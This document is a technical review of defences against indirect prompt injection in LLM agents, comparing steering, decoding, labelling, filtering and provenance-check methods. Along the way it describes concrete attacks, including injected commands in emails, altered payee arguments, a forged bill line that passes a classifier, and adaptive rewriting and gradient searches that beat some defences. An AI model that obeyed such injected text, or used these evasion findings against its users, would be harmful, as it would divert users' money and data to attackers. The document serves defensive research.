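The last row is the closest to the email agent, and V-Steer alone scored zero there. But the unsteered model also scored zero on this category when the instructions from different sources agreed, though it scored 91% when they were all in one message. It evidently could not handle the tool format at all, so the result doesn't show whether V-Steer would help a model that can. Adding V-Steer to a stated ranking raised the score from 1.5% to 11.0%, which is slight evidence that it might.

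V-Steer can match some trained models. Zeng and colleagues compared it with HieraCRO, a method that trains models on a large collection of system and user instructions. With the ranking stated in the prompt, V-Steer scored slightly higher on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. On Qwen2.5-7B, HieraCRO scored 41.8%, while V-Steer scored 33.0% with the stated ranking and 37.0% without it. Training did much better against attacks by users. After Mu and colleagues' RealGuardrails training, Llama-3.1-8B scored 85.5% on the safety categories, compared with 54.2% for V-Steer with the stated ranking. RealGuardrails training also needs no spans when the model runs.

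### What the steering costs

Ordinary questions contain no conflicting constraint to mark, so Zeng and colleagues measured V-Steer's effect on general ability with a variant, V-Simple, which boosts the whole system message and suppresses the whole user message. V-Simple lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, from 66.1% to 57.6%. Scores on IFEval and a set of reasoning tasks fell by about 2 points. Some loss is unsurprising, since V-Simple suppresses the question the model has to answer.

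Weaker suppression avoids most of the damage. When the researchers reduced the value vectors of the user's message by 25% instead of 75%, the model scored 64.2% on MMLU and still followed the system message in 60.6% of conflicts on Control Illusion, compared with 42.5% with the boost alone.

The loss in performance when nobody is attacking matters more to an operator, because most sessions contain no attack. On the version of IHEval in which all sources agree, V-Steer lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average score by only 2 points, from 55.6% to 53.6%. However, scores in the two safety categories fell by 8.6 and 7.5 points, so steering towards the system message made the model worse at following its safety rules when nothing in the prompt opposed them.

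High scores on these safety tests can also be misleading. When the researchers tested different boost strengths, resistance to forced replies kept rising, to about 90% at the strongest boosts. But they found that strong boosts could make the model's text incoherent, and an attack that demands certain words also fails if the model can't write properly. They chose their default strengths using 30 separate examples, so neither benchmark influenced the choice.

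### The label decides who wins

V-Steer strengthens whatever it receives as $A$ and weakens whatever it receives as $B$, regardless of who ought to prevail. Zeng and colleagues demonstrated this by swapping the spans in prompts where one user message contained two constraints, attributed for example to a company's chief executive and to an intern. Unsteered models tended to follow the higher-status speaker. When the researchers boosted the intern's constraint and suppressed the chief executive's, Llama-3.1-8B's rate of following the chief executive dropped from 42.1% to 14.9%. Across all the models and kinds of status they tried, the rate of following the higher-status speaker dropped from 31–61% to 8–23%.

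The method counteracted a social bias, as the researchers intended. But if faulty software labelled the injected email as $A$ and the operator's rule as $B$, the same steering would help the attacker just as effectively.

A model's attention patterns are a poor substitute for labels. A variant called V-Auto sorts one layer's attention heads into two groups by where they attend. For each group, it finds the shortest stretch of text that holds a set share of the group's attention, on the assumption that these stretches are the two conflicting instructions. On the short constraints of Control Illusion, Llama-3.1-8B followed the system message 34.2% of the time with V-Auto and 82.9% with V-Simple, which just uses the message boundaries. V-Auto also relies on role markers, since it boosts whichever stretch overlaps more with the system message.

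V-Steer's good results on IHEval depend on both role labels and the exact words of each conflicting constraint. IHEval's data files record those words, and V-Steer used them to choose which spans to steer. When only whole messages were marked, Llama-3.1-8B scored 33.8% instead of 38.3%, and Qwen2.5-32B scored 46.6% instead of 63.8%. Qwen2.5-32B scored 42.8% without steering, so most of its improvement came from knowing which words were in conflict.

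No operator has a record of which words conflict in a real inbox. A second language model can find them, and on Control Illusion, using its selections worked nearly as well as using the true spans once it had seen one solved example. In an email agent, though, the second model would also have to read the attacker's text, which could try to mislead it. Zeng and colleagues' prompts contained no such attempt.

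The alternative is to steer by labels alone. The table shows the weights that result from applying V-Steer's factors to the email agent's invented attention shares in one selected head. These weights no longer add up to one.

| Part of the input | No steering | Exact spans: rule up, injected sentence down | V-Simple: system prompt up, all else down | Operator and user up, tool result down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
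| Operator's rule | 0.05 | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| User's request | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.038 | 0.525 |
| Injected sentence | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Other tool text | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

V-Simple treats the user's and the attacker's text alike, so the injected sentence still outweighs the user's request by a third. The scheme in the last column follows all three ranks and works without identifying the hostile sentence, but Zeng and colleagues did not test it. It also cuts the influence of the emails to a quarter, and the agent needs those emails to write a summary. An operator could avoid this by boosting the trusted text without suppressing anything.

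### Where a reliable label comes from

The software that assembles the prompt can label text reliably because it fetched the text itself. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that labels every message and tool result, with one label for whether the data is trusted and another for who may see it. Data from a company database is labeled trusted and data from the public web untrusted, whatever the text contains. The software can label a result as a whole or field by field, so an email's delivery date and its body could have different labels.

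Labels become harder to maintain once the model starts writing. If an agent reads the operator's rule and a stranger's email and then drafts a note, nobody can tell exactly which words of the note the email influenced. FIDES therefore gives new text the most restrictive label of anything that went into it. With $T$ for trusted, $U$ for untrusted and $\sqcup$ for the combination of two labels,

$$T \sqcup U = U$$

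The note is untrusted even though the agent wrote it, so steering should not amplify the agent's own summary of the inbox when the agent rereads it.

Software that keeps only role markers can lose track of where text came from. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that agent software sometimes rebuilds a model's context so that tool text arrives under a user or system role. Steering by role would then amplify outside text as though a principal had written it. An operator who wants to steer by source should therefore use a record that stays with the text from the moment it enters the system, rather than the text's most recent role.

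Even with a perfect record of channels, someone has to assume which channels to trust. Costa and colleagues treat user messages, system messages and tool descriptions as trusted, so a postscript that a user pasted in without reading would also be trusted.

A labelling mistake also does a different kind of harm in steering than in FIDES, which uses labels to decide whether a proposed tool call may go ahead. If an email is wrongly labelled as trusted, FIDES lets through a call that the model has already proposed, whereas steering makes the model more likely to propose the call.

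### When one message mixes sources

Under the ratio rule, boosting a whole message cannot settle a conflict between instructions within it. In some of Laddha and colleagues' prompts, the system message contained both the operator's policy and a repository's configuration file. Whichever came second won only 11% to 36% of the conflicts, so order largely decided the outcome. If a malicious line in the configuration file came before the policy, it would keep its advantage even if the system message were boosted.

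The cautious rule for mixed text follows from the one for new text. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) state it in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* as the rule that anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. Applying this rule to a whole message would stop the postscript from getting a boost, but the user's own request would lose its boost too. An attacker could then weaken a user's instructions just by getting the user to paste something next to them.

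It is better to divide the message where the sources meet. When an operator's template inserts a customer's note into the system prompt, the template engine has the note's exact boundaries and can keep it out of the boosted span. A chat window could likewise record which part of a message was pasted, though this would be less conclusive because people also paste instructions they wrote themselves elsewhere. Where the boundary is uncertain, it is safer to err toward leaving text unboosted, since the model can still read and follow it at ordinary strength.

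Delegated authority raises the opposite problem, because the user may want the agent to act on outside text. Kolluri and colleagues let the agent ask the user to endorse untrusted data, which changes the data's label to trusted. In their example, an email contains a to-do list of ten items, each requiring an action that normally needs approval, and one endorsement replaces the ten approvals.

An endorsement made for this purpose would be too broad for steering. It would make the entire email eligible for a boost, including an eleventh item that an attacker had added, much as in OpenAI's example of the tampered company wiki. The software could instead boost only the user's sentence endorsing the list and leave the email at ordinary strength, but a stronger instruction to obey the email would still help the eleventh item somewhat.

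### Contrasting two passes that differ only in trusted text

Contrastive decoding can also use source labels, and it does not require anyone to find the injected sentence. Dong and colleagues ran a model twice with different system prompts and amplified the difference. In an agent, both runs could include the same inbox and differ only in the trusted text, so the attacker's influence might cancel out. The calculation below examines how far it would, though no published experiment appears to have tested this on injected text.

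Let $z(T, U)$ be the score of a candidate token when the prompt contains the trusted text $T$ and the untrusted text $U$. The score always splits into four parts:

$$z(T, U) = b + f + g + h$$

The baseline $b$ is the score with neither text present. The trusted text alone adds $f$, and the untrusted text alone adds $g$. The interaction $h$ is the remaining part of the score, which arises only when both texts are present. This split holds by definition, so it requires no assumptions about how the model works.

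Leaving out the trusted text gives $z(\varnothing, U) = b + g$, so the difference between the two runs is $f + h$. Amplifying this difference by a strength $\alpha$ gives

$$z(T, U) + \alpha\left[z(T, U) - z(\varnothing, U)\right] = b + g + (1 + \alpha)(f + h)$$

The injection's separate effect $g$ cancels in the difference, so the contrast doesn't amplify it. But $g$ is still in the final score at its original strength, because the contrast starts from a run that includes the injection. The interaction grows by the same factor as the operator's influence.

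Consider an agent that can begin only one of two tokens, a call to the mail tool or a summary. Let each number be the score of the call minus the score of the summary, so that a positive number favours the call. Suppose that $b = -3$, the operator's prompt contributes $f = -2$ and the injected sentence contributes $g = +4$. The run without the operator's prompt then has a total of +1, which makes the call 73% likely. With $\alpha = 1$, the result depends on the interaction:

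| Interaction | Chance of the call, normal run | Chance of the call after the contrast |
|---|---|---|
| None ($h = 0$) | 27% | 5% |
| The injected sentence undermines the rule ($h = +1.5$) | 62% | 50% |
| The operator's prompt gives emails authority ($h = +3$) | 88% | 95% |

With no interaction, the contrast works as hoped. The total in the normal run is −1, and doubling the operator's −2 brings it to −3.

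In the middle row, the injected sentence might be a command to disregard earlier instructions. It works largely by weakening the effect of other text, so it probably has a sizeable interaction. The operator's prompt makes a net difference of only −0.5, and doubling that barely helps. At $h = +2$, the injection would cancel the rule completely, and amplifying the contrast would have no effect at any strength.

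In the last row, the operator's prompt also tells the agent to carry out requests it finds in the mail. This makes the injected sentence more effective than it would be alone, and the contrast strengthens their combined effect. The same failure occurs when steering boosts a user's instruction to obey the accountant's emails.

Liu, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *IHDec*, use a different pair of runs that avoids the interaction in the difference. They take the scores without the conflicting lower-ranked text and subtract the scores without the higher-ranked text. In the notation above, this is

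$$z(T, \varnothing) - z(\varnothing, U) = f - g$$

The correction pushes towards following instructions in the trusted text and against following those in the untrusted text. In the two-token example, it equals −6 in all three rows. Adding half of it to the normal run would cut the chance of the call to 2%, 8% and 27%. The interaction is still present in the normal run, but the correction no longer magnifies it.

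The drawback of this protection is that $g$ contains everything the inbox contributes, including the names and facts that belong in a summary. To limit the damage, IHDec acts only at tokens where a lower-ranked role has more influence than a higher-ranked one. It measures a role's influence by how much the next-token probabilities change when the software hides that role's text. It also limits the damage by scaling the correction to a fixed size and reducing it by 3% with each token.

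In Liu and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.1-8B, IHDec raised the share of correct responses to conflicts involving tool results from 6.7% to 23.2%, though most responses were still wrong. On safety tests in which the instructions agreed, the score fell from 62.3% to 54.3%, a loss similar to V-Steer's. Text generation took about twice as long. The researchers used quite different strengths for different benchmarks, and an operator would not know in advance which one suited a new task.

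IHDec's test for influence could be a poor fit for an email agent. When the agent writes a summary, the inbox should influence most words more than the operator's rule does, but IHDec would treat this as a violation of the ranking. Contrasting only the trusted text avoids this problem because it doesn't reduce the inbox's influence.

A comparison of runs with and without the operator's prompt could borrow a technique from IHDec, in which Liu and colleagues keep every token in place and block attention to the hidden role's tokens. Deleting the prompt from the second run would move all the later text closer to the start of the input, and Laddha and colleagues found that order and message boundaries strongly affect which instruction a model follows. The two runs would then differ in more than the trusted text.

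Timing limits both kinds of contrast because the runs share whatever the agent has written so far. Once the agent has begun a call to the mail tool, the operator's rule may make little difference to how the call continues. The steering therefore has to succeed at the token where the agent chooses between the call and the summary.

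## Weakening instructions that arrive in untrusted text

An operator can also leave the trusted text unchanged and weaken instructions in whatever arrives through a tool. In the email agent, this would make the model less likely to follow any command in the inbox, and the software wouldn't have to detect the command first. CounterSteer, which Russinovich developed at Microsoft and published in September 2026, subtracts a steering vector from every token of every tool result. Adding the same vector made several models obey injected commands more often.

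### Finding a direction that controls obedience

Each model needs its own direction, which Russinovich gets by comparing the model's activations when it follows an injected instruction and when it resists one. Let $x_i$ be the average residual-stream vector over the tokens of the injected instruction in episode $i$. Some tasks attract more obedience than others, so a plain comparison would partly measure the topic. To prevent this, the method first subtracts $\bar x_{g(i)}$, the average over episodes with the same task and the same delegation of authority. The direction at a given layer is then

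$$d = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{i \in F}\left(x_i - \bar x_{g(i)}\right) - \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R}\left(x_i - \bar x_{g(i)}\right)$$

where $F$ is the set of episodes in which the model followed the injection and $R$ the set in which it resisted. Scaled to length one, the direction is $\hat d$.

Two preliminary checks rank the candidates: whether separate parts of the data give similar directions, and whether a direction still distinguishes obeyed from resisted injections at a level of claimed authority left out of the data. A candidate must then pass the causal test described earlier, with both the subtraction and the reversed edit. It must also pass a capability check, because a model that stops calling tools resists injection but can't do its tasks. To pass, the defended model must not fail to act more often than the undefended model does when there is no attack.

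The causal test ruled out some directions that predict attacks well. One candidate cleanly separated new attacks from harmless text, but steering with it left the attack success rate at about 30%.

The user-role direction had a similar problem in one of the two models that Russinovich studied most closely. In gpt-oss-20b, it overlaps considerably with the direction for obeying injections, and steering along it changes attack success. Successful injections also had higher Userness than failed ones at all 12 layers examined. In Qwen3-30B, the two directions are separate. Steering along the user-role direction did not change attack success, while an equally strong edit along the direction for obeying injections did, and Userness did not predict which attacks succeeded.

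Role confusion therefore explains obedience better in gpt-oss-20b than in Qwen3-30B. A defence that only made tool text look less like a user's words could work on gpt-oss-20b but fail on Qwen3-30B. CounterSteer blends eight parts of the obedience direction with one part of the role direction on gpt-oss-20b. It uses only the obedience direction on the other models.

### Subtracting it from every tool token

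Let $h$ be the residual-stream vector of a tool-result token at one of the steered layers. The software replaces it with

$$h' = \lVert h \rVert\, \frac{h - \alpha\sigma\,\hat d}{\lVert h - \alpha\sigma\,\hat d \rVert}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of activations along $\hat d$ in the data used to find $\hat d$, and $\alpha$ sets the edit's strength. The division restores the original length, so the edit changes only the vector's direction.

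Suppose the vectors have two dimensions, $\hat d$ is $(1, 0)$ and $\alpha\sigma$ is 3. A token in the injected sentence at $(3, 4)$ becomes $(0, 4)$ and, after rescaling, $(0, 5)$, so it no longer has any component in the obedience direction. An ordinary token from a newsletter at $(0, 5)$ had no such component to begin with, but it also moves, to about $(-2.6, 4.3)$. CounterSteer distorts harmless text in this way, but it never has to decide which words are an attack, so an attacker has no detector to fool.

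The edit is applied once, at three layers, while the model reads the tool result. It does not directly change the vectors for the operator's and user's messages or the model's own output, although later tokens attend to the altered vectors. The serving software needs only the start and end positions of each tool result, which it already records. gpt-oss-20b took 0.181 seconds to read the prompt with the edit and 0.182 seconds without it.

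CounterSteer does nothing about a postscript that a user pastes into a message, since that text is not in a tool result.

### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, gives an agent simulated office, banking, travel and chat accounts. It pairs ordinary user tasks with attacker goals planted in the emails, files and web pages that the agent reads. The agent works through each task with real tool calls, and programs then check the accounts to see whether it completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal.

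Russinovich ran the same 180 of its 629 pairs on five open-weight models:

| Model | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, CounterSteer | Ordinary tasks kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 47.5% | 7.9% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 48.9% | 7.2% | 94.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.9% | 0.6% | 92.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 22.2% | 5.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.0% | 5.0% | 100.0% |

The last column shows benign utility as a percentage of the undefended model's. For gpt-oss-20b, it was 85.2% before Russinovich corrected for unusual space and hyphen characters, which the benchmark's programs counted as errors. The perfect score for Llama-3.1-8B means little because the model completes only about a quarter of the ordinary tasks even without a defence.

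Weakening instructions in untrusted text can reduce performance more on harder tasks. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended tasks, the attack success rate against GLM-4.5-Air fell from 15.6% to 6.7%, but the model kept only 78.8% of its ordinary performance. For gpt-oss-20b, the attack success rate fell from 39.3% to 3.1%, and the model kept about 90% of its ordinary performance.

The subtraction also affects how well a model reasons about tool text. When Russinovich put test questions inside a tool result, gpt-oss-20b's score on school maths stayed at 91.2%, but its score on MMLU, the multiple-choice test, fell from 81.0% to 70.2%, and its IFEval score fell from 67.2% to 52.0%. The IFEval drop may be partly intended, since IFEval consists of instructions and the defence is meant to weaken instructions in tool text. It would still be unwelcome in a coding agent that is supposed to follow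 a project's README file.

Much of the loss in ordinary performance seems to come from the size of the edit. In an earlier AgentDojo run, two random vectors of the same size reduced ordinary performance by 22 and 27 points, compared with 15 for the fitted direction, though the differences could be chance. A better direction might therefore not reduce the loss much.

Russinovich also tested CounterSteer against attacks on an email assistant. The attacks came from LLMail-Inject, a public contest with over 460,000 submissions, and he replayed the 2,018 texts that had fully succeeded. In 2,052 attempts against gpt-oss-20b, they worked 128 times without a defence and never with CounterSteer. The undefended rate was low because contestants had written the attacks for other models, and they transferred poorly. Attacks developed by trial and error against the defended agent would be a harder test.

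### An attacker who rewrites the injection

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) automates such an attacker. It first ranks known injections by how many different user tasks each one hijacks. A language model reads the ranking, guesses why some injections failed and writes a new one. AutoDojo tests the new injection on the defended agent, adds it to the ranking with its score and repeats the process, usually six times. The attacker sees only which attempts succeeded, and the same injection has to work whatever the user asks.

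Rewriting attacks can make some defences much less effective. PIGuard, a classifier that looks for injected instructions, stopped all of AgentDojo's standard attacks on GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% succeeded after Ma, Li and colleagues used AutoDojo to rewrite them.

Russinovich ran six rounds of AutoDojo's rewriting against CounterSteer on 36 combinations of setting, attacker goal and injection point. CounterSteer cut the average attack success rate from 67.3% to 17.5% for gpt-oss-20b and from 73.0% to 18.8% for Qwen3-30B, but only from 37.7% to 30.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. Against the defended gpt-oss-20b, the starting texts succeeded 14.7% of the time before any rewriting, so the rewriting raised the success rate by less than three percentage points. Nobody has yet run AutoDojo against CounterSteer for more rounds.

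Russinovich also gave an attacker the exact vector and let it use the defended model's gradients to search for harmful strings. The attacker succeeded on 2 of 52 tasks. The defence evidently does not depend much on keeping the vector secret, at least for attacks that try to trigger a new tool call.

### How it compares with other defences

Among the rival defences, filters run a separate classifier over each tool result and delete what it flags. CachePrune finds the parts of the saved keys and values that contribute to obeying untrusted text and removes them. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) introduced AGRI, which uses a probe on the model's activations to check for an injection and, if the probe finds one, starts the model's reasoning with a warning. SecAlign retrains the model to ignore instructions in data.

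Russinovich tested them under the same conditions, in runs separate from those in the previous table:

| Defence | AgentDojo attacks, gpt-oss-20b | Ordinary tasks kept, gpt-oss-20b | AutoDojo attacks, gpt-oss-20b | AutoDojo attacks, Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 100% | 67.3% | 73.0% |
| CounterSteer | 9.1% | 90.6% | 17.5% | 18.8% |
| AGRI | 6.2% | 78.0% | 14.3% | 41.1% |
| CachePrune | 21.6% | 88.7% | 30.5% | 55.8% |
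| PromptGuard-2 (filter) | 20.5% | 100.0% | 52.7% | 67.0% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 1.1% | 58.2% | 16.6% | 36.0% |
| DeBERTa (filter) | 3.4% | 47.2% | 14.6% | not tested |
| SecAlign (retraining) | see below | 90.4% | 16.0% | not tested |

PIGuard and the DeBERTa filter stopped more attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark than CounterSteer did, but they deleted more than half of all harmless tool messages. PromptGuard-2 deleted no harmless messages, but when it caught an attack, it removed the whole message, including the information the user needed. As a result, gpt-oss-20b completed only 31.1% of user tasks under attack with PromptGuard-2, compared with 71.6% with CounterSteer.

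AGRI was slightly better than CounterSteer at stopping attacks on gpt-oss-20b, but it reduced performance on ordinary tasks more. On Qwen3-30B, it didn't reduce ordinary performance, but it defended poorly against AutoDojo. The probe often detected the injection and the warning appeared in the reasoning, yet the model carried out the attack. This resembles earlier findings that a model can represent an instruction's status without acting on it.

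SecAlign is CounterSteer's closest competitor. In a separate AgentDojo test with a shorter output limit, 9 of 180 attacks succeeded against SecAlign, 12 against CounterSteer and 62 against the original model. The difference between the two defences could easily be due to chance, so the choice depends on whether an operator would rather retrain the model or edit its activations.

Russinovich wrote the CachePrune code because no public version existed, and built much of the AGRI version from its published description. The inventors of the two methods might have got better results.

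### Reading attention and deleting words

Some defences try to find the exact injected words so that they can leave the rest of the text alone. Zhong, Miao and colleagues (2025) describe one such system, Rennervate, in *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*. As the model begins its response, Rennervate records how much attention each response token gives to each token of the outside text. A small network learns which attention heads and response tokens carry the most information, and combines these numbers into a score for each outside token. Rennervate then averages each score with its neighbours', deletes the tokens that still look injected and turns the rest back into text. If it flags enough tokens in a row, it also classifies the whole document as an attack.

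Zhong and colleagues tested Rennervate on five models and six datasets against 15 other defences, and found it the best at detecting and removing injections. They also report that it withstood two unfamiliar kinds of attack and attackers who knew about the defence. Their dataset contains 100,000 injections in 300 text-processing tasks. Those tasks are simpler than an agent's work, and Kawasaki and Lee's experiments showed that an attention detector can do very well on single exchanges but fail on AgentDojo. Rennervate may adapt better because it learns how to weight the attention heads, as Kawasaki and Lee's more successful classifier did. An agent would also have to wait for the check before carrying out any tool call, since the detector can't run until the model starts to respond.

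*Do Large Language Models Encode Instruction Overwrites?* (2026) steers towards the original instruction, the opposite of CounterSteer's approach. Linear probes at each layer distinguish a model carrying out its original task from one that has switched to the injected task. The probes' signal carried over to other models, attack wordings and established benchmarks, including StruQ and parts of IH-Bench. A single steering vector based on this signal made the models keep to the original task more often, without retraining or loss of their general ability to follow instructions.

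The designs differ in what they need to find out before they act:

| Method | What it reads | What it edits | Main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterSteer | The boundaries of tool results | Activations of every tool token | Agents, with fixed and adaptive attacks |
| Rennervate | Attention from the response to each outside token | The text itself | Injections in text-processing tasks, including adaptive attacks |
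| Overwrite steering | Layer activations that show which task the model is doing | Activations, towards the original task | Injection and instruction-hierarchy benchmarks |

When its detector is right, Rennervate can leave most of an email untouched, whereas CounterSteer always alters the whole email. When the detector is wrong, Rennervate either lets the full command through or deletes something the user needed. Overwrite steering assumes that the original and injected tasks compete. That fits an agent that abandons its summary to forward files, but it may be less useful when the agent finishes the summary and also forwards the files, as GPT-5 often did in the INFUSE tests.

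### Changing an argument in a legitimate call

An attacker can sometimes alter a tool call the user requested instead of adding a new one. If the user has asked the agent to email a report to a colleague, an injected sentence can try to change the address. If this works, the agent still sends the email, but to the wrong address.

CounterSteer did fairly well against fixed attacks of this kind. When Russinovich hid them in web pages, CounterSteer cut their success rate from 96.2% to 13.5% for gpt-oss-20b and from 100% to 17.3% for Qwen3-30B. The success rate of attacks that called for a different tool fell from 98.1% to zero in both models.

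Searching over wordings widened the gap. For each of 18 samples, Russinovich tried 24 ways of phrasing the injection, with different claims of authority and different voices. An attack on a sample counted as successful if any of the 24 worked. With injections that called for a new tool, CounterSteer lost 3 of 18. With changed arguments, the results were:

| Defence | Samples lost | Individual attempts that worked |
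|---|---|---|
| None | 18 of 18 | 70.8% |
| Spotlighting | 18 of 18 | 59.5% |
| CachePrune | 17 of 18 | 60.4% |
| CounterSteer | 13 of 18 | 30.3% |
| SecAlign | 1 of 18 | 0.2% |

Spotlighting puts visible markers around tool text and tells the model not to obey anything between them. SecAlign's result is impressive, though its training included the same 24 attack phrasings. Under a stricter count, which required the attacker's exact text to arrive, 1 of 18 attacks succeeded against CounterSteer and 3 of 18 succeeded with no defence.

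Some of the attacks that worked best against CounterSteer were bland corrections that claimed no special authority. Its steering vector came from injections that varied mainly in how authoritative they sounded, so a polite note that an address has changed may produce little activation along that vector. CounterSteer reduced the success of authoritative attacks by 65% to 79%, but reduced the success of a plain instruction by only 34%.

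The timing of the decision also differs. A probe on the injected tokens predicted whether the model would adopt the attacker's value barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.527. Probes at the end of the prompt did no better. When the model was writing the argument, the AUROC rose to between 0.82 and 0.90. In transcripts, the model typically quotes the injected sentence in its reasoning and then treats the value as correct, which may explain the rise. It writes the value about 1,300 characters into its output. By then the instruction is in text the model wrote itself, which CounterSteer does not edit.

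Russinovich also tried steering the output. At the strongest setting that left the model usable, the search still beat the defence on 11 of 18 samples. Linear probes could have missed an earlier trace of the decision, but so far neither place offers a reliable way to control it.

### A false line in a bill

Some attacks contain no command for steering to suppress. Ma, Li and colleagues describe a run in which the user asks GPT-4o-mini to pay a bill stored in a file. In the standard injection, the file also contains a note, written as if by the user, with an instruction to transfer money to the attacker. PIGuard removes most of the note, and the attack fails.

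AutoDojo's version looks like part of the bill. It adds an "account verification fee" of 0.01, lists the attacker's account as the payee and includes a note that the payment destination has changed. PIGuard lets all of it through, and the agent pays the attacker. No sentence in the altered bill addresses the agent. The attack works because the user asked the agent to pay the bill, which means sending money to the account listed on it.

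Agents are generally more vulnerable when the user lets outside text decide what they do. Ma, Li and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user leaves to such text. AutoDojo's attacks against GPT-4o-mini with the PIGuard defense succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user had specified everything, and 54.2% when the user had told the agent to do whatever some document said.

In Russinovich's main AgentDojo run on gpt-oss-20b, 36 of the 180 cases were tasks of the second kind, where the user's request told the agent to follow instructions in outside text. Attacks succeeded in 14 of these with CounterSteer, compared with 29 without it. With CounterSteer, no attack succeeded in the other 141 valid cases. Russinovich thought of dividing the cases this way only after looking at the failures, which makes the clean split less surprising, but the rule for dividing them uses only the user's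 request.

Banking remained the weak point under AutoDojo. Attacks there succeeded 45.8% of the time against CounterSteer and about as often against SecAlign, compared with 85.0% against the undefended model. The two defences work very differently, but they probably fail at similar rates because an agent that always knew whose instructions to follow would still pay a fake bill that looked real.

A stronger subtraction would not solve this. If it suppressed the payee's account number along with any commands, the agent could not pay genuine bills either.

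### Checking where a value came from

For both changed arguments and false data, Russinovich recommends a check outside the model on where each value came from. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes one such check. Before the agent reads any outside text, a separate language model reads the user's request and selects the permitted sources for the value of each sensitive argument. The payee of a transfer, for example, might have to appear in the user's request, in a message from a sender the user named, or in the user's own payment records. When the agent proposes a call, ordinary software looks for the exact value in the permitted sources and blocks the call if it isn't there.

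This check doesn't depend on the injection's wording. Ma, Xiao and colleagues prove that, for arguments under such a rule, it blocks any value found only in text an attacker can write. The proof assumes that the platform identifies senders correctly and that someone has listed every sensitive argument. On AgentDyn, ROPE reduced attack success against GPT-4o-mini from 49.6% to 0.3%, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the model completed from 46.7% to 36.7%.

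ROPE handles one form of delegation that steering cannot. In the earlier example, the email forged in the accountant's name would come from a verified address different from the accountant's, so ROPE would not accept a payee named only in that email. If the attacker had broken into the accountant's real account, the check would pass.

The false bill remains difficult to handle. In one test with no attacker, the user asked the agent to fetch an electricity bill and pay it. The payee's account number appeared only in the bill, so ROPE refused the payment. It would also have refused an attacker's number, and nothing in the bill could have shown which number was genuine. This kind of refusal accounted for 83 of the 96 failed ordinary tasks in which ROPE blocked something. ROPE would have allowed the payment if the payee had already been in the user's records, so in practice somebody has to approve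 the first payment to a new company.

ROPE also leaves some text unchecked, such as the body of an email the agent writes. In 21 of its 51 failures against fixed attacks, an injection got harmful content delivered to a legitimate destination, usually a phishing link in a message to a colleague the user had named. CounterSteer could help because the injection was an instruction to send the link. Russinovich suggests combining the two but did not test this.

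### Weakening one side and strengthening the other

CounterSteer could also be combined with a boost to trusted text, which Russinovich did not try either. V-Steer scales the two sides together, but only for spans that someone has marked as conflicting. The earlier example of influence at one attention head, with invented figures throughout, shows what a combination might do. The operator's rule pushes against calling the mail tool by 2 for each unit of attention, and the injected sentence pushes towards it by 1. Suppose that CounterSteer reduces the injected sentence's push to 0.25 and leaves its attention unchanged.

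| Steering | Operator's rule | Injected sentence | Net push towards the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.10 | +0.20 | +0.10 |
| Fourfold boost to the rule | −0.35 | +0.17 | −0.17 |
| CounterSteer | −0.10 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Both | −0.35 | +0.04 | −0.30 |

The two edits help in different situations. A boost needs something to strengthen, so it gives little protection if the operator never wrote a rule about sending mail. CounterSteer works without a rule, but it doesn't weaken commands hidden in text that a user pastes in. A strong operator rule could still stop those commands.

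Where each edit acts also matters. If the software boosts the rule throughout the prompt, the tool tokens will attend to it more strongly and their activations will change, so a direction found in the unboosted model may no longer fit them. Applying the boost only while the model writes its response would avoid most of this problem. The model would then process the tool result just as it did in Russinovich's tests, at least until the agent calls another tool.

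A steering vector for compliance is riskier than an attention boost because, if added at every position, it could cancel part of CounterSteer's subtraction. CounterSteer is sensitive to the strength of that subtraction. In one test on gpt-oss-20b, weakening it by a fifth raised the success rate of changed-argument attacks from 9.6% to 59.6%. An operator who wanted to use both CounterSteer and the compliance vector would have to use the source labels to avoid adding the vector to tool tokens.

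The boost reduces the attention the inbox gets and CounterSteer distorts its content, so using both could make summaries worse than using either alone. To limit the damage, an operator might be able to use a weaker boost than it would need without CounterSteer. Lowering CounterSteer's strength looks unwise, given how quickly its protection fell.

Neither edit helps with the false bill. Boosting the user's request makes the agent more likely to pay, and the subtraction has to leave the account number readable. Whether the money goes to the right place then depends on the payee check or on the user.

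## How to test whether amplification respects the source

To test amplification in a working agent, researchers would have to measure both how much better the agent obeys its principals under steering and how much more often it obeys an attacker. They could do this with open-weight models and mostly existing benchmarks. The design below is an untested proposal, and its worked examples use invented numbers.

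### The same words from different sources

The experiment starts by putting the same instruction, such as "End every message with the reference number 4471," in the system prompt in one version, in the user's message in another, and in an email that the agent reads in a third. The instruction is harmless, and a program can check whether the agent obeyed it. Because the wording is identical, any difference in obedience comes from the source or from something that changed along with the source.

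An instruction's position in the prompt is the factor most likely to change along with its source, and it can have a large effect. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, put two harmless exam questions in one prompt. A Llama 3 model trained with StruQ, an earlier defence against prompt injection, refused the first question 6% of the time and the second 90% of the time. Before that training, it refused them 0.5% and 4% of the time. If tool text comes late in the prompt, a model like this would seem to be responding to the source of the text when it is responding to its position.

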